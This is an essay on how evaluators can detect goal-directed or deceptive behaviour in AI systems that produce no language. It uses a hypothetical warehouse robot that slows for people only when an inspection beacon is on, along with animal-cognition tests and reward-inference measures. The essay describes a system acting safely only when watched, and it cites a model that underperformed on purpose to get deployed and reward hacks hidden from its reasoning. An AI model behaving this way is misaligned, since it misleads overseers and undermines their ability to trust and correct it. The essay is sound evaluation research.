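# Detecting deceptive or goal-directed cognition in AI systems that cannot produce language

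## Systems that only act, and what an evaluator is looking for

Many AI systems produce no language. A robot controller outputs motor commands, a game-playing agent outputs moves, and a trading program outputs buy and sell orders. People deciding whether such a system is fit for use can't question it in words, as they could a chatbot, but they still want to know whether it pursues a goal, whether it registers that someone is testing it, and whether it misleads those around it because it benefits from doing so. Work on these questions draws on machine learning, the philosophy of action, and animal psychology, which also studies subjects that can't be interviewed.

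Good performance does not establish what objective a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as language model agents grow more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence that they have the intended objective, because behaving well also helps them reach other objectives. The same reasoning applies to systems that act but cannot produce language.

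### A warehouse robot

An invented warehouse robot can illustrate the vocabulary. It carries crates between the shelves and the packing bench. Ten times a second it takes in an *observation*, which consists of camera images, distance readings, its own speed, the signal from a radio receiver, and a job sheet that lists the points at stake on the current crate. It then outputs an *action*, which is a setting for the wheels and the steering. The rule that turns observations into actions is its *policy*, in this case a neural network. The manufacturer trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error to increase a numerical *reward*. The robot earned points for each delivery, with more for a quick one, and lost many points for failing a safety inspection. One run from loading to unloading is a *rollout*.

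The site has a rule that robots slow to walking pace within two metres of a person. An inspector checks this while carrying a beacon that signals by radio that an inspection is under way. In hundreds of rollouts with the beacon on, the robot slows for everybody. Ordinary security footage later shows that it passes people at full speed when the beacon is off. The robot's driving has given the inspector a false belief about the robot.

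An evaluator's next steps depend on their access to the system. *Black-box access* covers only the policy's inputs and outputs. *White-box access* also includes the network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs).

The footage rules out incompetence, since it shows that the robot can slow down near people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute of research on AI "scheming", separates capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. With the beacon off, the robot has the capability to slow down but not the propensity, and at least four explanations for this fit the footage equally well.

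### Four explanations of the same footage

The most mundane explanation is a fixed reflex. Maintenance crews carry beacons on the same frequency, and to protect them an engineer once wrote a limiter that caps the robot's speed when a person is close and a beacon is on. Nobody trained the robot to do this, and the policy network may not be involved.

The next case is a learned response to a cue. In training, the deduction for passing a person too fast could occur only during an inspection, when the beacon was on. Trial and error therefore strengthened slow driving in that situation and fast driving in every other. The network now associates the beacon with slowing but contains no information about why slowing helped. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof the right number of times. Hans was in fact responding to his trainer,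 who unknowingly cued him by exhaling.

A third possibility is that the robot plans towards a goal. In this case it has a *world model*, internal information about how its actions change its surroundings, and uses it to form possible courses of action and evaluate their predicted results. During an inspection, the robot predicts that driving fast past a person will lead to a large deduction, while driving slowly will take only a few seconds longer, so it drives slowly. When the beacon is off, it drives fast. The robot treats the inspector in these predictions much as it would treat a wet patch of floor, as a condition under which driving fast has a worse result.

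The most sophisticated candidate is planning that takes into account what the inspector will believe. The robot's world model now includes an inspector who sees some things and misses others, draws conclusions and acts on them. The planner ranks slowing highest because it predicts that slowing will convince the inspector that the robot is safe, and that the inspector will then keep it in service.

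For the robot, the reflex and the cue response are the null hypotheses, the more mundane accounts that an evaluator would have to rule out before accepting the last, more alarming story. Summerfield and colleagues describe how researchers who taught apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s never stated a null hypothesis. When the psychologist Herb Terrace went through the recordings of his own chimp, he found that trainers had prompted the right signs without noticing, and that a simpler habit of signing until the treat arrived could explain the long strings of signs.

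Watching more footage of the same kind will not separate the four. Changing something might, and the evaluator has three things to change.

| | Beacon on, inspector visibly gone | Job sheet shows no deduction for a failed inspection | Beacon on, screen between inspector and aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflex | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Learned response to a cue | Slows, until further training weakens the association | Slows, until further training | Slows |
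| Planning towards a goal | Full speed, if the world model covers inspectors leaving | Full speed from the first rollout | Full speed only if the world model ties the deduction to line of sight |
| Planning around the inspector's belief | Full speed, if nobody can report back | Full speed, unless the belief brings some other benefit | Full speed, unless the inspector can find out another way |

Switching on the beacon in an otherwise normal aisle achieves little, because a planner with no other evidence will also treat it as a sign of an inspection. The robot needs a second source of evidence that conflicts with the first, such as seeing the inspector leave the building while the beacon is still on a shelf. An evaluator can tell the reflex from the learned cue by gradually shifting the beacon's frequency, though reading the limiter's source code would be quicker. A hand-written rule stops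 responding abruptly at the cutoff the engineer set, while a trained network's response more often changes gradually.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard tests that animal psychologists use to tell whether an action is goal-directed. In instrumental devaluation, an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one reward and watches whether it stops performing the matching action. In contingency degradation, the reward starts to arrive whatever the animal does, and an animal that has learned what its action causes performs the action less. Both tests rest on a definition given in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, in which goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of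 that outcome. A habit depends on neither. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) connects this distinction with one in reinforcement learning, between model-based methods, which predict results, and model-free methods, which store only how much reward actions have brought.

For the robot, devaluation means a job sheet that lists a deduction of zero for a failed inspection, and contingency degradation means an inspector who passes it however it drives. A trained network normally receives no reward once training is over, so an evaluator who devalues the outcome only by editing the scoring program changes nothing the robot can observe, and all four explanations predict the same slow driving as before. The change has to appear in the robot's observations, which is why the hypothetical robot has a job sheet. The training also must not have included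 zero-deduction sheets. If the network saw many of them, it could have learned a second association, from beacon plus zero to full speed, without any planning.

A failed manipulation can be mistaken for a finding, as a recent dispute about human habits shows. In several experiments, volunteers ate one snack until they were full, many kept pressing the key that earned it, and the researchers interpreted this as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They replaced food with money and made the devalued outcome a loss. Among 107 students, who had trained for one day or three, most now adjusted their responses, and the remaining habit-like responding was associated with weaker devaluation. A robot that keeps slowing after the job sheet changes may be acting on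 reflex, or it may be a planner that missed the change, so the evaluator needs independent evidence that the system registered it.

**The inspector's view** is the hardest of the three to get right. As *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* explains, nonverbal tests cannot easily distinguish a subject that attributes sight or knowledge to others from a "behaviour reader" with a stock of rules, for example that someone will approach an item if their eyes are open and their body faces it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way around this problem, summarised in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, which it can tell apart only by colour. The experimenter then observes how it treats other chimpanzees wearing them. It has never seen anyone behave in those goggles, so it has no rule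 about their wearers to apply.

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes a version with peepholes. Ravens hide food, and they hide it faster and return to improve the hiding place less often when another raven can watch through a window. The experimenters taught each bird to look through a peephole into the next room. They then closed the windows, opened a peephole and played raven sounds from a loudspeaker in the empty room. The ravens finished faster and returned less often than when the windows and peepholes were all closed, even though they could see no competitor whose gaze they could read.

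The result is suggestive, but the study tested only nine birds. Their finishing times did not differ significantly between the peephole condition and open observation, but with a p-value of 0.08 and so small a sample, this is weak evidence that the two conditions were alike. The ravens made more caches outside the peephole's line of view than inside it, an average of 2.78 versus 1.78, but the difference could be due to chance. In the study already mentioned, dogs did not use their own experience of a barrier to infer what others could see.

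An evaluator could copy the design by letting the robot drive behind a new kind of plastic sheet that blocks its camera, then hanging the sheet between the inspector and the aisle. If the robot sped up on the first encounter, that would count heavily against the reflex and the cue response. It would still not establish that the robot's plans involve the inspector's *belief*, because a planner might have a general rule that a blocked line of sight means no deduction. A test for belief needs an inspector who has a clear view and still reaches the wrong conclusion. For example, someone could swap the robot's number plate with another robot's while its cameras record the swap. A planner with only the line-of-sight rule would slow down as usual, but one that models what the inspector will conclude could drive past at full speed in plain view, because the inspector would blame the other robot.

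One such trial proves little. Bugnyar and colleagues use a criterion from the psychologist Andrew Whiten, under which an animal shows evidence of representing a mental state if it groups many dissimilar causes and effects under one internal code. Sheets, swapped plates and delayed video feeds have little in common visually. If the robot changes its driving appropriately the first time it encounters each one, a separate rule for each is a less plausible explanation. With white-box access, the evaluator can also look for that internal code.

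### Goal-directedness, situational awareness and deception

Three terms recur in this field. Each can be defined functionally, by what a state or behaviour does, without any claim about consciousness.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's actions are explained by their tendency to bring about some outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. It defines a decision as goal-directed with respect to an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis that the system is optimising for that outcome predicts the decision well. In the paper's example, a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, as we would expect if it were trying to get the cheese. The warehouse robot's driving closely matches what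 we would expect if it were trying to keep its points up, but is a poor match for trying to keep people safe.

This definition is looser than the psychologists' one. A learned response to the beacon that involves no prediction of results can fit "keep the points up" just as well as planning does, as long as conditions resemble those of training. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) also argues that no such measure is objective, since it reports only how well a formal model fits a system. Goals can also be described at any level of detail, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. "Avoid deductions" and "avoid deductions until the certificate arrives" predict identical footage. This objection seems right, but an evaluator can still make claims about goals. Each claim has to name the outcome and the alternatives the evaluator compared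 it with, whichever formal measure is in use.

*Situational awareness* is an internal state that tracks the system's own circumstances, such as being tested or watched, and affects what it does. The term is broader in work on language models. Summerfield and colleagues include a model's knowledge that it is an AI, that people may be evaluating it and that its outputs affect its later training. They also distinguish knowing how evaluations work in general from using the fact that one is happening now. Only the second has a clear counterpart in a robot. The most important word in the definition is "tracks". A circuit that registers the beacon tracks inspection, rather than just the beacon, only if it still follows inspection when one occurs without the other.

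*Deception* is the most disputed of the three. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available definitions. The simplest, making a false statement, is useless for a system that makes no statements. The remaining definitions are based on either effect or intention.

The survey defines deception by its effects, using a definition from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response brings the sender an actual or potential gain, if that response is rational given what the receiver believes, and if the receiver's belief doesn't match the sender's. The first two conditions apply easily to a robot. The third reintroduces a mental state, the sender's belief, so that needs a functional definition too. In this limited sense, a system believes something if it acts as it would after observing that the thing was true, and would act differently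 after observing that it was false.

A definition of deception based only on effects covers a very wide range of cases. It includes the engineer's speed limiter, which misleads the inspector and keeps the robot in service, though calling the limiter deceptive seems unreasonable. Chen and colleagues narrow the definition with three observable signs of a strategy: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs reliably in similar contexts, and it demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. The limiter doesn't show the first sign because it operates whether or not there is anything to gain.

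Definitions based on intention are stricter. They require the system to intend that the observer believe something that is false and that the system does not itself believe. The last condition excludes honest errors. For example, a robot that shows an inspector the wrong speed because its speedometer is faulty misleads the inspector but does not deceive them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a behavioural test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire,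 so the car's destruction was a side effect. To apply the test to the robot, an evaluator would guarantee that the inspector will believe the robot is safe however it drives. If the robot stops slowing down, creating that belief was part of its reason for slowing. If it still slows down, the false belief was a side effect.

The behavioural form of the test requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. The evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their definition in terms of the agent's own beliefs and preferences, provided that the agent picks the best policy under every such change and switches only when the new policy is strictly better. Real networks do not meet that condition exactly, and without it an evaluator using the test can ascribe intention to almost anything that adapts. In an example from the paper, GPT-4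 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about. Any guarantee given to a warehouse robot could also convey unintended information.

For systems without language, a middle course works best, defining deception as behaviour that causes a false belief in an observer and is selected or chosen because it does so. A robot that plans around the inspector's belief chooses the behaviour, but training can also select it. If human inspectors issued the deductions in training, and slowing for the beacon survived because it fooled them, then even a simple cue response counts as deceptive, much as a harmless fly's wasp stripes do, although the robot has no representation of anyone's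 belief. But if the deductions came from an automatic speed log that happened to run only while the beacon was on, nobody's belief helped shape the behaviour, and the same driving is a plain training fault. The two histories can produce identical networks, so an evaluator can distinguish them only by checking the training record.

### What is lost without language, and what remains

The most obvious loss is that evaluators can't question the system. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took a transcript and added a question at the end, asking whether it came from an evaluation. Language models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with high sensitivity. Evaluators can't use this test on the warehouse robot because it can't answer questions.

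An evaluator of a system that only acts also has no written reasoning to read. In another experiment they describe, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of mathematics questions right. It scored worse than it did without that information, and it wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The robot that slows down leaves no such record. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from the safety card of Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% alongside training pressure on the reasoning text.

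The lack of language output also makes white-box work harder, though less obviously. When researchers find a recurring pattern of activation in a language model, they can list the words it makes more likely. If those words are "exam", "grader" and "test", they roughly indicate what the pattern represents. In the robot's network, a pattern might favour slightly less power to the left wheel, and researchers need other methods to work out what it represents.

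Evaluating systems without language avoids some problems that arise with language models. Summerfield and colleagues point out that language models train on texts full of human schemes for deceiving people and gaining power, which the models may copy. They also note that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. A policy trained only on distance readings and wheel speeds has not been exposed to such texts, so if it misleads an inspector, it cannot be imitating them.

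Four kinds of evidence remain. The first is the robot's actions, which the evaluator can collect in simulation thousands of times from exactly the same starting point, as nobody could with a raven. The second comes from controlling the environment, including the beacon, the job sheet and the sheet of plastic. The third, available with white-box access, is the network's internals. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen fact from the activations, can test whether the network carries the information that an inspection is under way. A *causal intervention*, which changes the activations during a run, can test whether that information affects the driving. The fourth is the training record, which includes the reward formula, the logs and saved copies of the network from earlier stages, and shows whether a deduction ever arrived with the beacon off.

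Vision-language-action (VLA) models are a borderline case. These robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "bring the blue crate to bench four", and output movements. Developers commonly build them on networks already trained on large amounts of text, so the point about never having read a story does not apply to them. An evaluator can change their apparent situation by adding to the instruction that no inspection will take place today, then check whether the robot's speed changes. Some versions also write a short plan before they move, which gives the evaluator written reasoning to examine, with all its weaknesses. The rest accept questions as input but can respond only by moving.

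## What behaviour can reveal about goals in principle

An evaluator who has watched the warehouse robot long enough to predict every move it makes on the site may still not know what it is trying to achieve. How much they can work out depends on what they can assume about the robot's competence and whether they can put it somewhere new.

### Inferring a reward from actions

Reinforcement learning turns a reward into a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes the other way. It starts from a policy and a description of the environment, and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns points to situations) under which that policy would be the best one available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and proved a condition that every such reward must meet, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,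 restate. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state of the environment. Pπ and Pa give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires the policy's choice in every state to lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would.

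These are linear inequalities, and usually a whole region of rewards satisfies them. For example, suppose reward A gives 10 points for reaching the exit of a maze, and reward B gives the same 10 points plus 3 for crossing a blue tile on the way. Both rewards subtract one point per step, and each maze has two routes.

| | Total under reward A | Total under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| First maze, 6 steps, crosses the tile | 4 | 7 |
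| First maze, 8 steps, misses the tile | 2 | 2 |
| Second maze, 6 steps, misses the tile | 4 | 4 |
| Second maze, 8 steps, crosses the tile | 2 | 5 |

In the first maze, the six-step route is best under either reward, so an observer cannot tell which reward an agent has, however long they watch it there. In the second maze, an agent with reward A takes the short route and an agent with reward B takes the long one.

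More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. They compare data sources by their invariances, meaning the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged, and they compare uses of the inferred reward in the same way. In the maze example, the difference between A and B is harmless if the agent will only ever run in the first maze, but it matters as soon as someone moves the agent to the second.

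### Choosing the environments

The evaluator can use the second maze to measure how much an agent values the tile, as well as whether it does. An agent makes the two-step detour only if the tile is worth more than two points to it. By varying the detour's length, the evaluator can close in on the tile's exact worth, halving the remaining range each time.

Amin and Singh turn this idea into a general result. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from how we write rewards down. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, changes no decision in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Experimental* ambiguity is the kind in the first maze, where the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that create different incentives. An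 observer who can set any transition probabilities, on a fixed set of states and actions, can remove experimental ambiguity. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), for d states and a permitted error of ε. If the observer has to choose from a fixed menu of environments, always choosing the one that reveals most is close to the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to overcome the ambiguity of a single one, aiming to find a reward that carries over to new tasks.

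*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the assumptions behind this encouraging result: the agent sees everything relevant, it maximises its reward perfectly, it generalises perfectly to every new environment, and the observer is free to design those environments. An evaluator with a good simulator may well have that freedom, but perfect generalisation is much harder to assume of a trained network. A robot that takes the eight-step route in an unfamiliar maze may value the blue tile, or it may be navigating badly because the maze is new to it.

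Experiments also can't rule out the hypothesis that an agent has zero reward everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent between all actions, so anything it does is optimal, including exactly what a tile-lover would do in maze after maze. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring their method to find the right reward only when the agent's reward isn't constant. That is reasonable if we already know the agent has a goal, but an evaluator often doesn't know that.

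### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is perfectly competent. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward and a *planner*. The planner turns rewards into policies and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy. Any reward is then compatible with any policy, because some planner maps that reward to that policy.

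Every policy fits at least three pairs of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. In the first pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless of reward. In the second, the agent gains a point whenever it does what the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the agent loses a point whenever it does what the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

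Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy, doesn't rule out these pairs, even though they look like cheating. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the three pairs above contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as a pair can be. A sensible account of a person, with real preferences and a realistic list of biases, is longer. Reversing the signs in that account gives a pair of about the same length with exactly the opposite reward. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define, but avoiding the conclusion by choosing a different language would require a contrived one. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward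 that can't be derived from the behaviour itself.

I think this should worry someone evaluating a robot less than it should worry the designers Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, who want a machine to infer a person's reward and then maximise it.

If the inferred reward will be acted on, picking the wrong pair of planner and reward means pursuing the wrong reward, and the loss can be at least half of the worst possible. An evaluator mostly wants to predict what the robot will do. For that purpose, a robot that competently avoids accidents is equivalent to one that seeks accidents but always picks the wrong means, because the two drive identically everywhere. The difference matters if a developer upgrades the planner and leaves the reward unchanged. The other two pairs have a different weakness. A reward for "doing what the policy does" yields no prediction for a maze the robot has not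 yet entered, whereas a reward for "reaching the exit" does.

### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

Some researchers try to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to any goal, rather than identify which goal it has. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, quantifies the idea that a goal is worth ascribing to an agent when it predicts the agent's behaviour.

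To score a policy against a utility function U (another name for a reward), they need to know what an agent pursuing U would do. Assuming a perfect agent would be too strict, so they build a family of imagined agents, one for each level of success. Each member is as random as it can be while still achieving its level, so it carries no assumptions beyond "this agent gets this much of U". In a step-by-step environment the family has a single dial, β. At β = 0 the imagined agent acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The score is

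MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln pβ(action taken) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in a rollout, k is the number of available actions, and E is the average over rollouts of the real policy. The evaluator finds the imagined agent that best predicts the real one, then subtracts the score of random guessing from that agent's score. The result is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

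Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one better than the other. If it picks the better one 50% of the time, the best predictor is random guessing and the score is 0. If it does so 90% of the time, the best predictor assigns 90% probability to the better action. That predictor's average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is about 0.37 nats. At 100%, the score reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that picks the *worse* action 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

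The version of MEG an evaluator uses depends on which utility functions they want to test. For a single utility function, they use the formula as it stands. For a class of functions, such as all those a certain neural network can express, they take the highest score that any member achieves. They can also name a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and consider every utility function over it. With a neural network, the search can miss the best candidate, so the result is only a lower bound.

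MacDermott and colleagues tried the first two versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that pushes it one square towards the cliff 30% of the time. It gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 at the cliff, and loses 1 at any other square. In one experiment, they lengthened the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each length.

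| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half as the goal gets larger, though not quite steadily, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy heads for the *nearest* goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that cares about only those squares. If the class contains the true reward, the right-hand figure in the first row should be at least as high as the other. It is lower, probably because the search was imperfect.

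In the other experiment, a good policy acted at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were close to zero. The wide gap at 10% probably arises because the imagined agents make mistakes mostly where mistakes lose little reward, while this policy was just as likely to take a random step beside the cliff as anywhere else. An evaluator could easily take the score of 2.4 to mean that the policy was barely goal-directed, although it acted optimally nine times out of ten.

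One theorem in the paper bears directly on deception. If an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. Suppose the warehouse robot's driving affects its inspection deduction only through the inspector's report. Then the robot will score at least as high for the report as for the deduction, and the score can't show whether it tries to influence the report for its own sake or as a means of influencing the deduction.

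### A ratio instead of a prediction

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure designed to be easier to compute. It compares several ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero almost everywhere, so the agent has to look many steps ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under a more goal-directed method divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. A realistic system has too many possible policies to list, but a classifier trained to predict which method produced a policy can estimate this ratio. If the training data contain equally many policies from each method and the classifier assigns probability q to the more goal-directed one, the estimated ratio is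 q/(1 − q).

The test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. In half of them the agent followed a policy optimised for a reward, and in the other half it followed a random policy. The most informative feature was whether the agent stayed in place. Under policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed, the agent stayed still less often and could reach more states. A neural network classified the policies no better than logistic regression.

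MEG scores a policy against named goals, while the ratio shows only that the policy resembles the product of *some* optimisation. This gives the ratio an advantage when the evaluator has no idea what the goal might be, but it also depends on assumptions about what goals are like. For example, a robot whose only goal was to guard a doorway would stand still, and a classifier like this one could easily give it a low score for doing so.

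In the mouse and cheese example, the same behaviour can get a different ratio depending on which rewards are considered. The cheese is on the left or the right, and a mouse that follows a fixed rule has four options: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left, or always go right. If the policy is chosen at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If random rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half of them favour going to it and half favour avoiding it, so cheese-seeking has a ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, or 2. If the rewards depend only on which side the mouse ends up on, cheese-seeking is never the best policy and its ratio is 0.

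### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, because of this kind of dependence, no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue mostly by cases, some of which are much stronger than others.

In one case, the maze contains no cheese. Every strategy for getting cheese is then equally good, so wandering about is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and the mouse seems to count as directed towards something it can't affect. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. MEG gives both a score of 0, because the mouse can't influence the target and the stone has only one available "action", which scores ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are *equally* directed towards the missing cheese. This is true but not a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides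 no evidence of the goal.

The black hole is a better example. Whichever way the mouse turns, it ends up inside. If the target variable is "in the black hole", the mouse has no influence over it and scores 0. If the evaluator treats the two ways in as different outcomes, the mouse can score above 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, scores depend on the evaluator's choices. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. A policy that is strongly directed towards something the evaluator forgot to measure can also get a misleadingly low score.

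The CliffWorld results support Rajcic and Søgaard's point that a goal can be described at any level of detail. With a goal region of four squares, the policy scored 18.9 for the reward that produced it and 35.4 for a narrower one, so the narrower reward fit its behaviour better than the real one. An evaluator could still tell the two apart by blocking the nearest goal squares and watching whether the agent goes on to the others, much as the second maze separated rewards A and B.

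A low score can also reflect poor ability rather than a weak goal. Suppose a mouse badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell, so it picks the right side only 60% of the time. It scores 0.02 nats, barely more than an indifferent mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard mention measuring an agent's capabilities first, then comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow, as a possible remedy.

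The hardest case for the formal measures involves two mice racing for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or can't smell the cheese, and that depends on what each expects of the other. The diagrams behind MEG represent a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, and the game-theoretic alternatives quickly become too hard to compute. If the mouse being tested is a trained network whose weights no longer change, the evaluator can partly avoid the problem by freezing the other mouse's policy too and treating it as part of the environment. That doesn't work when the other agent is a human inspector who learns from each visit.

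They also raise doubts about looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature, because many different networks can pursue the same goal. The experiment is weak support for so broad a claim. Raw weights are hard to read, since reordering a network's units changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour, and they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may be to blame. Running the networks on data from both tasks would probably have shown which task most of them had learned.

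Rajcic and Søgaard's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that a goal-directedness score is always relative to a set of variables, a class of candidate goals and a model of how agents err. Two evaluators who agree on those will get the same score and can check it against behaviour in new environments. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as tools, provided that users state the assumptions openly.

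### What broad competence implies about knowledge

Planning starts from a goal and a world model and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, recovering a model of the environment from an agent's policy and the goals it has been set.

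The theorem concerns an agent that takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the ramp, then be at the top on the next step", and it can include alternatives, either of which is enough. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. It must also always be possible to get from any state to any other, which excludes accidents from which the agent can't recover.

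In the proof, the evaluator offers the agent a choice. Suppose a robot that drives at a wet ramp reaches the top with probability 0.7, and the evaluator wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices. The evaluator sets this goal: "Drive at the ramp ten times. Either turn left first and then succeed at most r times, or turn right first and then succeed more than r times." The robot's first turn shows which alternative it is pursuing. With r = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent turns right. With r = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it turns left. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the evaluator can infer that the probability is near 0.7 without watching the robot attempt the ramp.

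An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but not by much if it is to stay competent. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, a failure rate of 10% and goals up to depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. It tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent's error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having a useful estimate of how often unannounced inspections happen.

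Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee gives no useful limit on the error. The recovered model's average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the goal depth the agent could handle well on average.

The theorem does not cover two kinds of agent, both common among systems without language. Short-sighted agents, which pursue only what happens on the next step, need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's policy, even if it performs perfectly. Narrow agents, such as a trading program trained only to make money or a game agent trained only to win, take no goal as input,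 so nobody can offer them the choice. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the warehouse robot has a world model, and a learned response to the beacon could still explain its driving.

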